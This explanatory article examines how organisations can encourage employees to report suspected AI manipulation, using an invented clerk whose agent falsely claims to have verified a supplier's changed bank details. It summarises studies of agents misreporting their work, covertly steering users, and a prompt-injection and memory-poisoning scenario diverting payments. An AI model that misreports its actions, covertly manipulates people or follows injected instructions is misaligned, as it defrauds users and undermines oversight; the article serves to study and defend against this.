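# How Organisations Can Get People to Report Suspected AI Manipulation Instead of Hiding Their Mistakes

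## Why would someone hide that an AI misled them?

AI systems at work draft documents, check records and prepare payments, and a person often approves the result. If the system misleads that person, the employer may be able to find out only from them. Reporting it is awkward because it usually means admitting that they believed the system and acted on its answer. Research on how organisations can encourage such reports is new and draws on older fields, such as aviation, where staff have long had to report their own mistakes.

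In an invented example, an accounts clerk at a manufacturing firm works with an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can read email, look up records and carry out tasks with little supervision. One morning the agent prepares a change to a supplier's bank details and requests approval. The firm requires someone to ring the supplier first, on the number already on file. The clerk asks whether anyone has done so. The agent answers that it has verified the new details, and insists on this when the clerk asks again. The clerk approves the change at ten o'clock, and $40,000 goes to the new account. At eleven the supplier sends an email with the old account number in its footer, and the clerk starts to doubt the change. Nobody else has noticed anything. The clerk could tell the bank and a manager now, or say nothing and hope that the supplier really has changed banks.

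Several causes would look the same to the clerk. An outsider may have planted the change. A threat guide from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that works on software security, describes a similar scenario in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a company's AI assistant reads, the assistant replaces a vendor's bank details with the attacker's, and a trusting employee sends the money. The firm itself may also have set up the agent to keep approvals moving, or the agent may have reported a check that it never made.

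AI agents often mislead users about their own work, with no attacker involved. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve different models to review sets of files small enough for the models to take in at once. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final answer misled the user by claiming a full review or not mentioning the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file. The researchers compared each answer with the log of what the agent had done, so the result doesn't depend on assumptions about intent. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case closer to a bank change. After clicking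 a Pay button, an agent reported a "Payment has been completed" message that had never appeared, then created real calendar entries from reservation details it had not seen.

An AI system manipulates someone when it covertly steers their beliefs or decisions, whether because of its training, its operator's instructions or an outside attacker. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, define manipulation more narrowly, as steering toward an objective hidden from the user, and note that the person may take it for ordinary helpful advice. An agent that falsely claims to have run a check only because its training favoured answers that sound finished might fall outside their definition. Anomalous model behaviour is a wider term for anything an AI system does that people wouldn't expect from its instructions or normal use, whether or not harm follows. The clerk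 can report such behaviour without first working out whether it was manipulation.

The clerk is an operator, a person who runs, supervises or approves the actions of an AI system at work. A user only converses with the system or uses its output, like a sales colleague who asks the same agent for a supplier's address. The clerk's name is on the approval, which broke a common rule. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, a guidance sheet on fraudulent transfers, advises people never to make payment changes without verifying with the intended recipient. The clerk cannot fully describe what the agent did without disclosing that they skipped the phone call to the supplier, so the report is a self-report, one that reveals the reporter's own error or rule-breaking. If the clerk had phoned the supplier before approving, the event would have been a near miss, meaning an event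 that could have caused harm but did not, and the clerk would have had no mistake to admit.

### From the event to a useful report

The firm can use what the clerk knows only if the clerk notices that something is wrong, suspects the AI system, decides to tell somebody, finds a way to report it and gets a response. If any of these five steps fails, the firm learns nothing from the incident.

Many cases of AI manipulation probably go unreported because nobody notices them. The invented clerk noticed only because an email happened to arrive. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, inserted manipulative turns into AI conversations with 150 participants, and 80% flagged none of them. An agent can also seem trustworthy while misleading someone. The incidents behind the risk ranking in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025)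 include cases where polished explanations led human operators to approve harmful actions. Operators with a long queue of approvals have little time to check each one.

The clerk may notice the odd account number but not suspect the AI, blaming the supplier, a typing error or a lapse of memory instead. Asking the agent again is a poor test if agents' accounts of their own work are unreliable. The activity log is better evidence, though a hurried reader can misjudge that too. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of AI agents trading with one another, agents looked up stock immediately before 51.4% of their false claims about transfers and 15.9% of their true ones. A stock lookup cannot show whether a past transfer took place, so someone skimming such a log would see that the agent had checked something but might not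 notice that the check was irrelevant.

To report the incident, the clerk has to admit both skipping the call and relying on the agent. Relying on AI can count against a worker by itself. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), evaluators penalised three extra uses of AI advice slightly more than one wrong answer. Some people routinely hide their use of AI. The 19 workers interviewed for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) treated removing the traces of AI from their work as a skill, and some took pride in doing it well. Anyone with that habit has to break it to report that an AI misled them. The clerk is also unsure of the facts. If the supplier has in fact changed banks, the clerk will have made a false report (a good-faith report of something that turns out to be harmless) and admitted breaking a rule for nothing.

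A clerk who has decided to report what happened still needs to know whom to tell. The bank can try to stop the payment, the IT department can switch off the agent, and the developer can look for the fault, but none of them will necessarily inform the others. The choice of channel also affects who learns the clerk's name. The recipient of a confidential report knows who sent it but withholds the name, while nobody knows who sent an anonymous one. Anonymity would do little to protect this clerk, because a report that helps to recover the payment has to give the account, the amount and the date, and inside the firm those details identify whoever approved it.

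The organisation is responsible for the last step, which begins with triage, the first sorting of reports into those that need action and those that do not. The clerk's report needs action within minutes, so an inbox read only on Fridays would be too slow, even if the firm could truthfully tell an auditor that it has a reporting system. The clerk's colleagues will also hear how the report was handled, and may remember that when they have something to report themselves.

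Rewards, penalties and promises of leniency mainly affect whether people report what they suspect. They cannot make anybody report a deception that nobody has noticed. Suppose, for illustration, that one operator in five notices something wrong, half of those suspect the AI, half of those who suspect it are willing to tell, and the reporting channel never fails. The reporting rate, meaning the share of relevant events that somebody reports, is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. An incentive that persuaded every suspicious operator to speak up would double the rate to 10%. To raise it further, the firm would have to help people notice and interpret what they see, through warnings, training or readable logs.

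Suspecting a problem and reporting it are not entirely separate. A clerk who dreads the consequences may avoid calling the supplier, because the call could turn a vague doubt into something the clerk has to report. Fear can therefore stop people from checking a suspicion as well as from reporting it. A channel that takes thirty seconds to use instead of half a day also makes reporting easier, even if what happens to the person afterwards stays the same.

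### What an hour's delay costs

Money sent by bank transfer can sometimes be recovered. The victim asks the sending bank to recall it, and in the United States the FBI can also ask the receiving bank to freeze the account, along with any accounts the money was then moved to, if the victim's information identifies them. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the bureau began this process in 3,900 cases in 2025, and 58% of the money at stake was frozen ($679 million of $1.16 billion). The FBI reports 61% for domestic transfers; subtracting those cases from the total leaves about 52% for transfers abroad. FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, is most likely to intercept or recover a fraudulent wire transfer when law enforcement is told within 72 hours. Frozen money still has to be recovered, and since 2015 FinCEN's programme for transfers abroad has helped stop $1.8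 billion and recover just over $1 billion.

Both agencies urge victims to contact their bank immediately, but neither gives recovery rates by the hour, so these figures cannot show what the clerk lost by waiting from ten until eleven. They also cover only reported cases that the authorities took up. Still, they suggest that silence is expensive, because much of the money may be recoverable at first, and the clerk's hesitation comes before any delay by the bank, the FBI or, for a transfer abroad, the foreign authority.

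More than the payment may be at risk. If the same agent serves other staff, it may be giving them the same assurance while the clerk hesitates. OWASP describes attackers who plant false information in an agent's persistent memory, which the agent then uses in later sessions. If twenty clerks each approve one change of bank details in an eight-hour day, two or three more changes will go through during an hour's silence. Other software may also act on the bad data. Sotiropoulos and colleagues include false signals that cascaded through automated pipelines among the failures that early adopters have already experienced.

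A bank recall fixes none of this. Someone has to suspend the agent or clear its memory, and to do that they must be told that the agent may be at fault. The clerk could easily leave that out. Saying "I entered the wrong account number" might be enough to start the recall, and the clerk wouldn't have to discuss trusting a machine over the firm's procedure. The firm might then recover its $40,000 and leave the agent running.

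### Honest errors, reckless ones and other people's

A clerk deciding whether to speak will want to know how the firm treats people who own up. Aviation's best-known answer is just culture, which punishes recklessness and deliberate harm but not honest errors. EUROCONTROL's *Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment* (2006), guidance for European air traffic control, would spare front-line staff punishment for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but not for "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts". It rejects a blanket no-blame rule, on the grounds that employees would not find an amnesty for every unsafe act credible and might think it unjust. The clerk's case is hard to classify. The clerk knew about the phone call and skipped it, which sounds like a wilful violation. But if the firm had taught its staff to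 rely on the agent's verification notes, or if most colleagues would have done the same, it looks more like an honest error that the firm helped cause.

A penalty waiver is a promise not to punish an error if the person reports it. It protects a clerk who promptly reports a mistaken approval, but not one whose mistaken approval an auditor finds months later. Just culture instead judges the approval itself, so it would treat both clerks' approvals the same way, though the firm could still judge the second clerk's months of silence separately.

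Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing by others or by an organisation, so neither arrangement is a form of it. A whistleblower typically fears retaliation from the people they expose, while a self-reporter fears a penalty that may be fair, for something they did. Protection against retaliation therefore does not automatically help the clerk, whose employer could say it disciplined them for skipping the call, not for reporting. A person can also do both at once. Suppose the clerk learns that a manager had told the software team to make the agent press for quick approvals, and had ignored earlier complaints. Reporting the manager would be whistleblowing, and reporting the $40,000 would still be a self-report, even if both went into one email.

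### Why the evidence comes from phishing, aviation and medicine

Studies show how often AI agents misstate their own work, and experiments show how people respond to manipulation in a chat window, but there is little field evidence about employees who had to report that an AI misled them. The best evidence on what makes people in that position speak up or stay silent comes by analogy from three fields where organisations have faced a similar problem for longer.

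Phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to obtain passwords or money, is the closest comparison. An employee believes a message, acts on it, has second thoughts and must decide whether to tell the security team. One early report can protect colleagues who received the same message. Phishing is also unusually easy to measure, because many organisations test their staff with fake phishing emails and know how many they sent, who clicked and who reported. But a phishing email comes from a stranger, whereas the clerk's employer supplied the agent and told staff to use it. That could make the mistake easier to excuse, or it could make the report feel like a complaint about a project that management is proud of.

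Aviation also resembles this case because pilots and air traffic controllers work with automated equipment and often report events in which they had a part. EUROCONTROL observed that without a just culture, people fear sanctions more, particularly when they were partly or fully responsible for what they are reporting. Aviation has long had rules that protect reporters, so it is the natural place to look for evidence on leniency. But unlike an accounts clerk, pilots and controllers have licences to lose and an outside safety regulator to report to.

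A nurse who gives the wrong dose because the chart was wrong is in much the same position as the clerk, since the nurse was also supposed to check the information. Researchers can also search patient records for errors that nobody reported, which is possible in few other workplaces. However, the harm falls on a patient, which may push staff toward reporting or toward silence more strongly than a missing payment would.

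## Do people notice when an AI is manipulating them?

In experiments, most people fail to notice when a chatbot manipulates them, and some who do notice follow its advice anyway. This evidence is directly about AI, but nearly all of it comes from paid volunteers chatting with a bot. Unlike the clerk, who was an operator, they were users, and they had little to lose by believing the bot.

### One click to flag a manipulative message

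In an experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation on the pros and cons of social media. The chatbot sent each person 28 messages. The researchers had scripted manipulation into ten of them, using each of five tactics twice, while a language model generated wording to suit the conversation. Two of the researchers later read a sample of the messages without seeing the script. Each found manipulation in 45 of the 51 messages that were meant to contain it, and in 2 of the 99 that were not.

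Every manipulative message led to a choice. In the Paris task, for instance, the chatbot described one hotel warmly and the other in a single flat sentence, although the favoured hotel cost more and had lower Google ratings. Participants could also click a small flag on any message they thought was manipulative.

The researchers split participants into five groups of 30. One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing on the five tactics beforehand, and one of these also practised writing a manipulative message. For the last two groups, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked whenever a separate AI model detected a tactic, then named the tactic and asked a question about the message. One of these two groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

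The 80% who flagged nothing were spread across all five groups, so the median participant in each group flagged none of the ten messages. Participants with no help flagged an average of 3.7% of messages. The lowest group average was 0.7%, among those who had to type replies, and the highest was 10.7%, among those who had practised writing a manipulative message. The groups were small, so these differences could be due to chance. When participants were asked afterwards to rate how present manipulation had been on a scale from one to seven, every group averaged between 3.1 and 3.6.

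Clicking the icon is itself a small report, and some people may have had doubts but not bothered to click, so a missing flag doesn't prove that a person noticed nothing. In the groups with the dog, the tool had already warned people. Still, this report took one click and involved no confession, so the clerk's report would be much harder to make.

Results varied by tactic:

| Tactic | What the chatbot did | Messages flagged | Advice followed |
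|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Flattered the user, then made a suggestion | 4.0% | 77.0% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Claimed human memories or sensations | 14.0% | 73.3% |
| Sneaking | Slipped in a topic the user had not raised | 2.0% | 68.0% |
| Harmful generation | Encouraged something unwise, such as showing client names in a presentation | 2.0% | 60.0% |
| Brand bias | Described one option warmly and its rival flatly | about 7% (calculated from the group averages) | 29.3% |

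Flattery worked best and drew few flags. Participants most often flagged the AI's claims to human experience, yet they followed the advice that came with those claims almost as often. These totals don't show whether the same people did both. The reported rate of following harmful advice is probably too low, because that advice came at the end of each task, where 54 of 300 choices went unanswered and were counted as refusals. Without those, participants followed it about 73% of the time. Brand bias may have been easier to resist because participants saw two named options side by side.

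People who trusted the AI more tended to follow more of its steered advice and report less manipulation. If that pattern holds at work, the staff most likely to be misled are also the least likely to report it. But the correlations were modest, and the researchers measured trust only after the conversation, so the conversation could have affected it.

The experiment has other limits. With groups of 30, it could detect fairly large effects but not small ones. Each tactic came at a fixed point, just before a decision, and participants weren't spending their own money. Real manipulation might be subtler, but people with their own money at stake might read more carefully.

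### Noticing the steering and following it anyway

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite two shopping experiments that asked people whether they had noticed any steering. The larger one, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a large catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Among people using an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% chose one, which is close to chance. Among those using a chatbot told to push the sponsored books, 61.2% did.

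Only 22.3% of the people steered by that chatbot said afterwards that they had perceived any bias. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, fewer people chose a sponsored book (40.7%), but fewer perceived bias (14.6%). The chatbot slanted its advice partly by omission. Shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when it hedged about the others or described them only briefly, and a shopper who hasn't read those books has little chance of noticing what it left out.

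The few people who did notice were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured. Their answers were correct 80.1% of the time, or 68.0% when the chatbot was hiding its intent. Most failures to identify the manipulation therefore came from people who suspected nothing rather than people who suspected the wrong thing.

In an older experiment, people noticed much more often. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, had 528 people in Britain discuss two Haruki Murakami novels with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4, then pick one. Afterwards, 61% said the assistant had tried to influence them, and nearly all of those knew which book it favoured. But the researchers offered a £2 bonus for correct answers about the steering. They had also told everyone beforehand that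 the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and few employees get such a hint about the software they work with.

Reversing the direction of the steering would have changed the choice of about 36% of participants, and the assistant still had a significant effect on those who had noticed it. The study's design weakens this as evidence that awareness fails to protect people. Participants were asked about steering after they chose, so some may have worked out what had happened only when asked. The purchase was also hypothetical and the two novels had similar ratings and prices, so a person could notice the steering and have no reason to resist it.

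### Warnings that change decisions

Warnings can change what people do without making them much more likely to flag a problem. In the experiment with the cartoon dog, participants without help followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations, and 50% chose the worse hotel. Among those given dismissible warnings, the figures were 53.7% and 13%. Yet this second group flagged barely more messages than the first (4.3% against 3.7%) and, on average, rated the amount of manipulation lower than any other group did.

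Requiring participants to type a reply to each warning did not detectably help. They followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which was not statistically distinguishable from the rate in either the unaided group or the group with dismissible warnings. The two briefed groups followed about 60%. That drop may be real, but the experiment was too small to confirm it.

Among participants with dismissible warnings, the detector missed an average of 1.3 of the ten scripted manipulations and raised 4.1 false alarms on messages that the script had left neutral, so roughly a third of its warnings were wrong. The compliance figures cover only the steered choices, so they don't measure whether warned participants also became suspicious of good advice.

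A general notice may do less than a warning about a particular message. When Salvi and colleagues told shoppers in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled each of those books "Sponsored", 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the notice and labels. That difference was small enough to be chance. The researchers suspect that shoppers took the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the slant in the chatbot's arguments.

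Smith and colleagues tested a more explicit kind of warning with DISARM, an interface that shows users which words are manipulative and why. Their 488 American participants each picked a topic they felt unsure about and exchanged seven to ten messages with a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful goal, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, every reply that used a manipulative tactic carried a tag, which they could click to see the phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic and a possible hidden motive.

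Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought a statement on their topic was. Their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction. The disclosures also reduced participants' trust in the chatbot's ethics and good intentions more than they reduced their intention to act on its advice.

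People seldom challenged the chatbot about its motives, even with the tags on screen. In 40.5% of the 1,927 messages from participants who saw the disclosures, the person carried on without resistance. In 28.4% they disputed the advice, and in 4.6% they confronted the chatbot about its intentions. The experiment did not measure reporting, and participants had to send at least seven messages, so it can't show how many would have walked away or told somebody. But it suggests that a person can know about manipulation and treat it as bad advice to argue with, without thinking of it as an incident.

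In DISARM, the chatbot wrote down its intended tactic before each reply, and the tags came from that plan, which an employer usually wouldn't have. When the researchers tried an AI classifier that saw only the conversation, its agreement with human readers was barely better than chance, and the two human readers agreed with each other only moderately. The detector behind the cartoon dog did better, matching the script on about 80% of messages, but it was looking for five fairly blatant tactics. Reliable warnings about subtler manipulation may need more evidence than the text of a chat.

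### When hidden persuasion has little effect

Covert influence can be weak. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for everyday tasks in the longest of these experiments, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. After four weeks, some voters' chatbots began arguing against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

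Eight weeks of covert persuasion by the chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation. Covert persuasion moved the share of people who supported a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. The chatbot had few opportunities to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the message.

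People who used the covertly persuasive chatbot did sense something. They rated it about 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them than users of the ordinary version rated theirs, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it. Such slight, vague unease could lead people to stop using a product, but it would give them little to report.

These results are reassuring about slow political persuasion, but they apply poorly to the clerk. An agent that handles payments doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up, because every request for approval is already about the decision it could distort. The shoppers are a closer match because they had come to the chatbot to make a choice. Even the chatbot that hid its intent sold them more sponsored books than one that only listed those books first (40.7% against 26.8%).

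### Can operators see more than users?

An operator may have a better chance of noticing manipulation than someone who only chats with an AI, because an agent's actions leave logs and an unexpected payment may stand out more than a slanted sentence. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. The study used 16 web tasks, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box or an extra item slipped into the shopping cart. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of an AI agent doing the other eight, with the option of stopping it.

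In ten of the tasks, people overseeing the agent avoided the trap more often than people working alone. They did so equally often in four tasks and less often in two. Overseers typically stepped in when the agent did something they didn't expect, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Their results were partly due to the agent itself, which the researchers had chosen because it avoided more traps than the others they tested.

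Yet overseers were less likely to notice the manipulation itself. People said they had noticed none 66% of the time when watching the agent and 59% of the time when working alone. Several overseers had looked only at the item or tab the agent chose. An operator might therefore stop an odd action without realising that anyone was being manipulated, and report it as a glitch or not at all.

Operators are also more likely to notice manipulation when it produces a visibly wrong result. Of the people working alone, 70% caught the extra item in the cart. When a page hid relevant information, only 20% of people avoided the trap alone and 33% did so while overseeing the agent. The clerk's case is more like the hidden information, because a change of bank details is routine and nothing on the approval screen would have looked odd unless the clerk knew that the verification had never happened. The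 comparison is indirect, though, because in this experiment the websites were the manipulators and the agent could be manipulated too.

### What a reward cannot buy

Of the shoppers whom the chatbot openly pushed, 22.3% perceived bias, compared with 14.6% when it hid its intent. If an employer had paid shoppers to report steering, and everyone who perceived bias had reported it, reports would have come from those same percentages. A larger reward might make people look harder, but it could also encourage guesses. When the search page listed sponsored books first, the few people who suspected bias were right about 24.4% of the books they named, little better than picking at random.

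When staff can't notice manipulation on their own, they need warnings, or the organisation needs checks that don't rely on them, such as audits of agents' logs. Velez and colleagues suggest a similar check for chatbots, with outsiders testing whether answers to the same prompts have become more slanted. Independent checks also give the organisation a figure to compare with the number of staff reports, as simulated phishing does for email.

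Warnings can also make people less likely to report. A person who heeds one may avoid the harm and move on, and the organisation will hear nothing unless the warning tool keeps a record that somebody reads. If the person ignores the warning, they have another mistake to admit. Had the clerk dismissed an alert about the supplier's new bank details, reporting the payment would have meant admitting to that as well as to the missed phone call.

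## What does a person stand to gain or lose by reporting?

A clerk who reports that an agent may have lied faces immediate embarrassment and perhaps a penalty. If the clerk stays silent, they lose nothing unless somebody finds out, but then they usually lose more than they would have by confessing early. Economists who study law enforcement have analysed similar choices, mainly for firms that break environmental or safety rules. A small model like theirs shows what would have to change before the clerk spoke up.

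### When hiding is the cheaper choice

The model has six quantities:

- **p** is how likely the clerk thinks it is that a mistake really happened, from 0 to 1.
- **q** is the chance that the firm would discover a real mistake, and trace it to the clerk, without a report.
- **F** is the penalty if the firm discovers a mistake that the clerk did not report.
- **R** is the penalty if the clerk reports and the mistake is real.
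- **c** is the effort and embarrassment of reporting, which the clerk bears even if nothing was wrong.
- **b** is anything the clerk gains by reporting, such as thanks, a clear conscience or a reward, which researchers have tried with phishing reports.

On average, reporting costs the clerk pR + c − b, and hiding costs pqF. A clerk who weighs only these costs reports when

pR + c − b < pqF

The units are arbitrary, since only the comparison matters. Suppose the firm's penalty is 10 for a concealed mistake and 2 for a reported one, and reporting takes 0.5 in effort and embarrassment and brings no benefit. The clerk expects any loss to look like ordinary outside fraud, so puts the chance of discovery at one in ten. If the supplier has confirmed by phone that the new account is not theirs, p is 1. The clerk then expects to lose 2.5 by reporting and 1 by hiding, and so hides the mistake, even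 though the firm punishes concealment five times as heavily as an honest report. If the firm waives the penalty for reporters, the clerk loses only 0.5 by reporting, and so reports.

A clerk who has seen only the old account number in an email footer is less sure, and might put p at 0.2. The expected loss from hiding is now 0.2, because there is probably nothing to find. Reporting still means a loss of 0.5 even with the penalty waived, so the clerk hides again. Reporting becomes worthwhile once c falls below 0.2, for instance to 0.1, perhaps because the clerk can press a button instead of writing a statement for a manager.

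| Belief (p) | Penalty after a report (R) | Effort (c) | Cost of reporting | Cost of hiding | Clerk's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Hide |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Report |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Hide |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Report |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Hide |

When p is 0.2, taking one point off c saves the clerk a whole point, while taking one point off R saves a fifth of a point. Making reporting easier therefore matters more than offering amnesty when suspicions are weak. But it isn't enough by itself. In the last row, the clerk has the button but still hides because the penalty remains.

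An easier channel also brings in more false reports. With the penalty waived, the clerk reports any suspicion above 50% if c is 0.5, and any above 10% if c is 0.1. If people judge their suspicions accurately, about nine in ten reports made at about 10% suspicion will be false, and somebody has to sort through them.

Any penalty for skipping the phone call also belongs in c, because the clerk faces it even if the supplier really has changed banks. If the firm waived penalties only for mistakes that caused a loss, it would end up punishing people for reporting a suspicion that turned out to be wrong.

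A one-in-ten chance of discovery may be too low for a missing payment, since an unpaid supplier will complain and the firm may look up who approved the change. If the clerk expects that and puts q at 0.9, the expected loss from hiding a definite mistake is 9, and the clerk reports it even without a waiver. The one-in-ten figure suits mistakes with no obvious victim, such as signing off a contract review in which the agent left files unread. If the model is right, employees will hide those mistakes more readily, and they are also the ones an organisation is least able to find by itself.

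A waiver can also encourage a frightened clerk to phone the supplier and check. When R is 2, the clerk would hide even a confirmed mistake, so the call cannot change the decision and the clerk might avoid making it. When R is 0 and c is 0.5, a clerk who sees a one-in-five chance of a mistake can phone first and report only if the call confirms it. That cuts the expected loss from 0.2 to 0.1 (a one-in-five chance of losing 0.5), so the call is worth making if the trouble of it is less than 0.1.

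### Does forgiving people make them careless?

A firm might expect people to take less care if it is lenient with those who report. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to a model in which an authority catches only some of the people who cause harm. In this model, self-reporting saves the authority money because it doesn't have to detect the people who come forward. It also benefits people who dislike risk, because those who report face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one.

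Leniency need not make people less careful, because they are deterred by the loss they expect, and someone who plans to hide a mistake expects to lose only qF. For the clerk, that is 1, a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 10. The penalty of 2 for reporting adds no deterrence, because a clerk who hides the mistake never receives it. If the firm cuts that penalty to 0.4, a clerk who is sure of the mistake reports it, for a total loss of 0.9. Someone deciding whether to skip the phone call expects to lose nearly as much as before, but the firm now hears about the mistake.

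A full waiver is more than this clerk needs in order to report. It lowers the clerk's expected loss from a mistake to 0.5, half of what it was under the old rule. If clerks phone suppliers partly because they fear the consequences of a wrong payment, some may now skip the call. Raising the penalty for concealment wouldn't restore that fear, because a clerk who intends to report doesn't expect to incur it. Checking more payments would restore it. If q rose from 0.1 to 0.3, clerks who hid a mistake they were sure of would expect to lose 3, so they would report it even at the original penalty of 2.

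How much this matters depends on whether people choose their mistakes. The threat of a penalty might change a clerk's decision to skip a phone call, but misreading a digit isn't a decision. Aviation is a better test of the worry than arithmetic.

Another reason for leniency is that early reports allow early repair. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) models polluting firms that, if they hide a violation, clean up only when the authority catches them. The longer they hide it, the longer the damage continues. Delay also does harm after a bank transfer, because the money is easiest to recover at the start.

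Suppose that recalling a $40,000 payment the same day recovers half of it on average, while an auditor who finds the mistake months later recovers nothing. If ten such payments go wrong in a year and clerks hide them all, the firm loses $400,000. If a waiver leads clerks to report all ten at once, it loses $200,000. Even if the waiver also made clerks more careless, the firm would still lose less than $400,000 as long as fewer than twenty payments went wrong. These figures leave out the benefit of learning that the agent is faulty, which could be worth more than the payments.

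The economists were writing about polluters and other rule-breakers who know what they have done and deal with a public authority that sets its penalties in advance. The clerk may not know whether anything went wrong, and deals with a manager who also decides on pay and promotion. If the firm promises an R of 0 but the clerk expects the report to come up again at the next performance review, the clerk will act as though R were higher.

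### What it costs to admit using AI

Part of c is the time it takes to fill in a form. For many people, the larger part is probably what colleagues will think of them. Studies of attitudes to AI at work give some idea of how large that part might be.

Many employees already conceal their use of AI. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Among employees, 57% admitted using AI in non-transparent ways, such as hiding that they had used it or presenting its output as their own, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The survey was anonymous, but the researchers suspect that the real figures are higher because people tend to understate conduct that looks bad.

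Employees who are unsure whether they broke a rule may also find it hard to guess the penalty, and may assume it will be severe. In the same survey, 56% had used AI tools at work without knowing whether this was allowed. Only two in five said their employer had any policy or guidance on generative AI, and nearly one in five didn't know.

Strict rules can make reporting harder. Under a ban on generative AI, an employee who reports a misleading chatbot also admits to having used it. Use of AI that broke the employer's rules was most common where the employer had banned generative AI (67%), followed by workplaces with a policy to guide its use (56%) and those with no policy (33%). Part of that gap exists because any use breaches a ban, and some employers may have imposed a ban because staff were already misusing the tools. Employees who stay silent may also be unlikely to be found out. Of the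 employees who used AI, 70% used free public tools, and their employers would often have no record of those conversations.

People who keep quiet about using AI are right to expect disapproval. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments with 4,439 people for *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*. Dolan (2025) describes the experiments in detail in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first, 497 participants imagined doing a work task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to say which tool they had used. In the next, 1,215 participants read about employees who had received help from AI, from a person or from nobody. The participants rated employees helped by AI as lazier, less competent and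 less diligent than the others.

The other two experiments suggest that the penalty depends on the audience and the task. When 1,718 people acted as hiring managers, those who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. In the last experiment, the penalty disappeared for a digital task that clearly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails. All the participants judged strangers from a short description, and Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker between people who already know each other.

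People can be judged less competent for using AI even when their work is no different. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) gave reviewers the same computer code but different accounts of how an engineer had written it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and marked women and older workers down further.

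*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, which found that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, and that those exposed by somebody else lost the most trust. In the model's terms, R includes some loss of trust and F includes a larger one, so a person who thinks discovery is unlikely may still do better by staying quiet. Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust*, traced the loss of trust to a sense that the person's way of working was unusual, showed less commitment and was less authentic. They warn that this loss can encourage people to conceal their use of AI in future.

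The clerk's employer supplied the agent, so admitting to using it should be less awkward than admitting to secretly consulting a public chatbot. The clerk's embarrassment comes from having believed it. These experiments mostly tested reactions to using AI, not to being fooled by it, so they are only a rough guide here. The penalty for using AI may also shrink. *Inspired or entitled*, a study of how workers respond to colleagues' AI-assisted performance, argues that as the tools become standard, observers learn less about someone from knowing that they use them.

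Shame may matter more than a colleague's opinion, because a person can feel it before anyone else knows about the mistake. The evidence comes from research on criticism at work, not on security mistakes. *Shame or Anger* describes shame after negative performance feedback as a feeling of inadequacy that brings self-blame and a tendency to withdraw. An employee who withdraws after being deceived is unlikely to report it. *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback* proposes that criticism from a human leader causes more shame than criticism from an AI system. If that carries over to reporting, people might find it easier to admit a mistake on a web form than to their line manager. But admitting a mistake voluntarily is different from being criticised, and a form would do little to reduce shame if every report went to the manager anyway.

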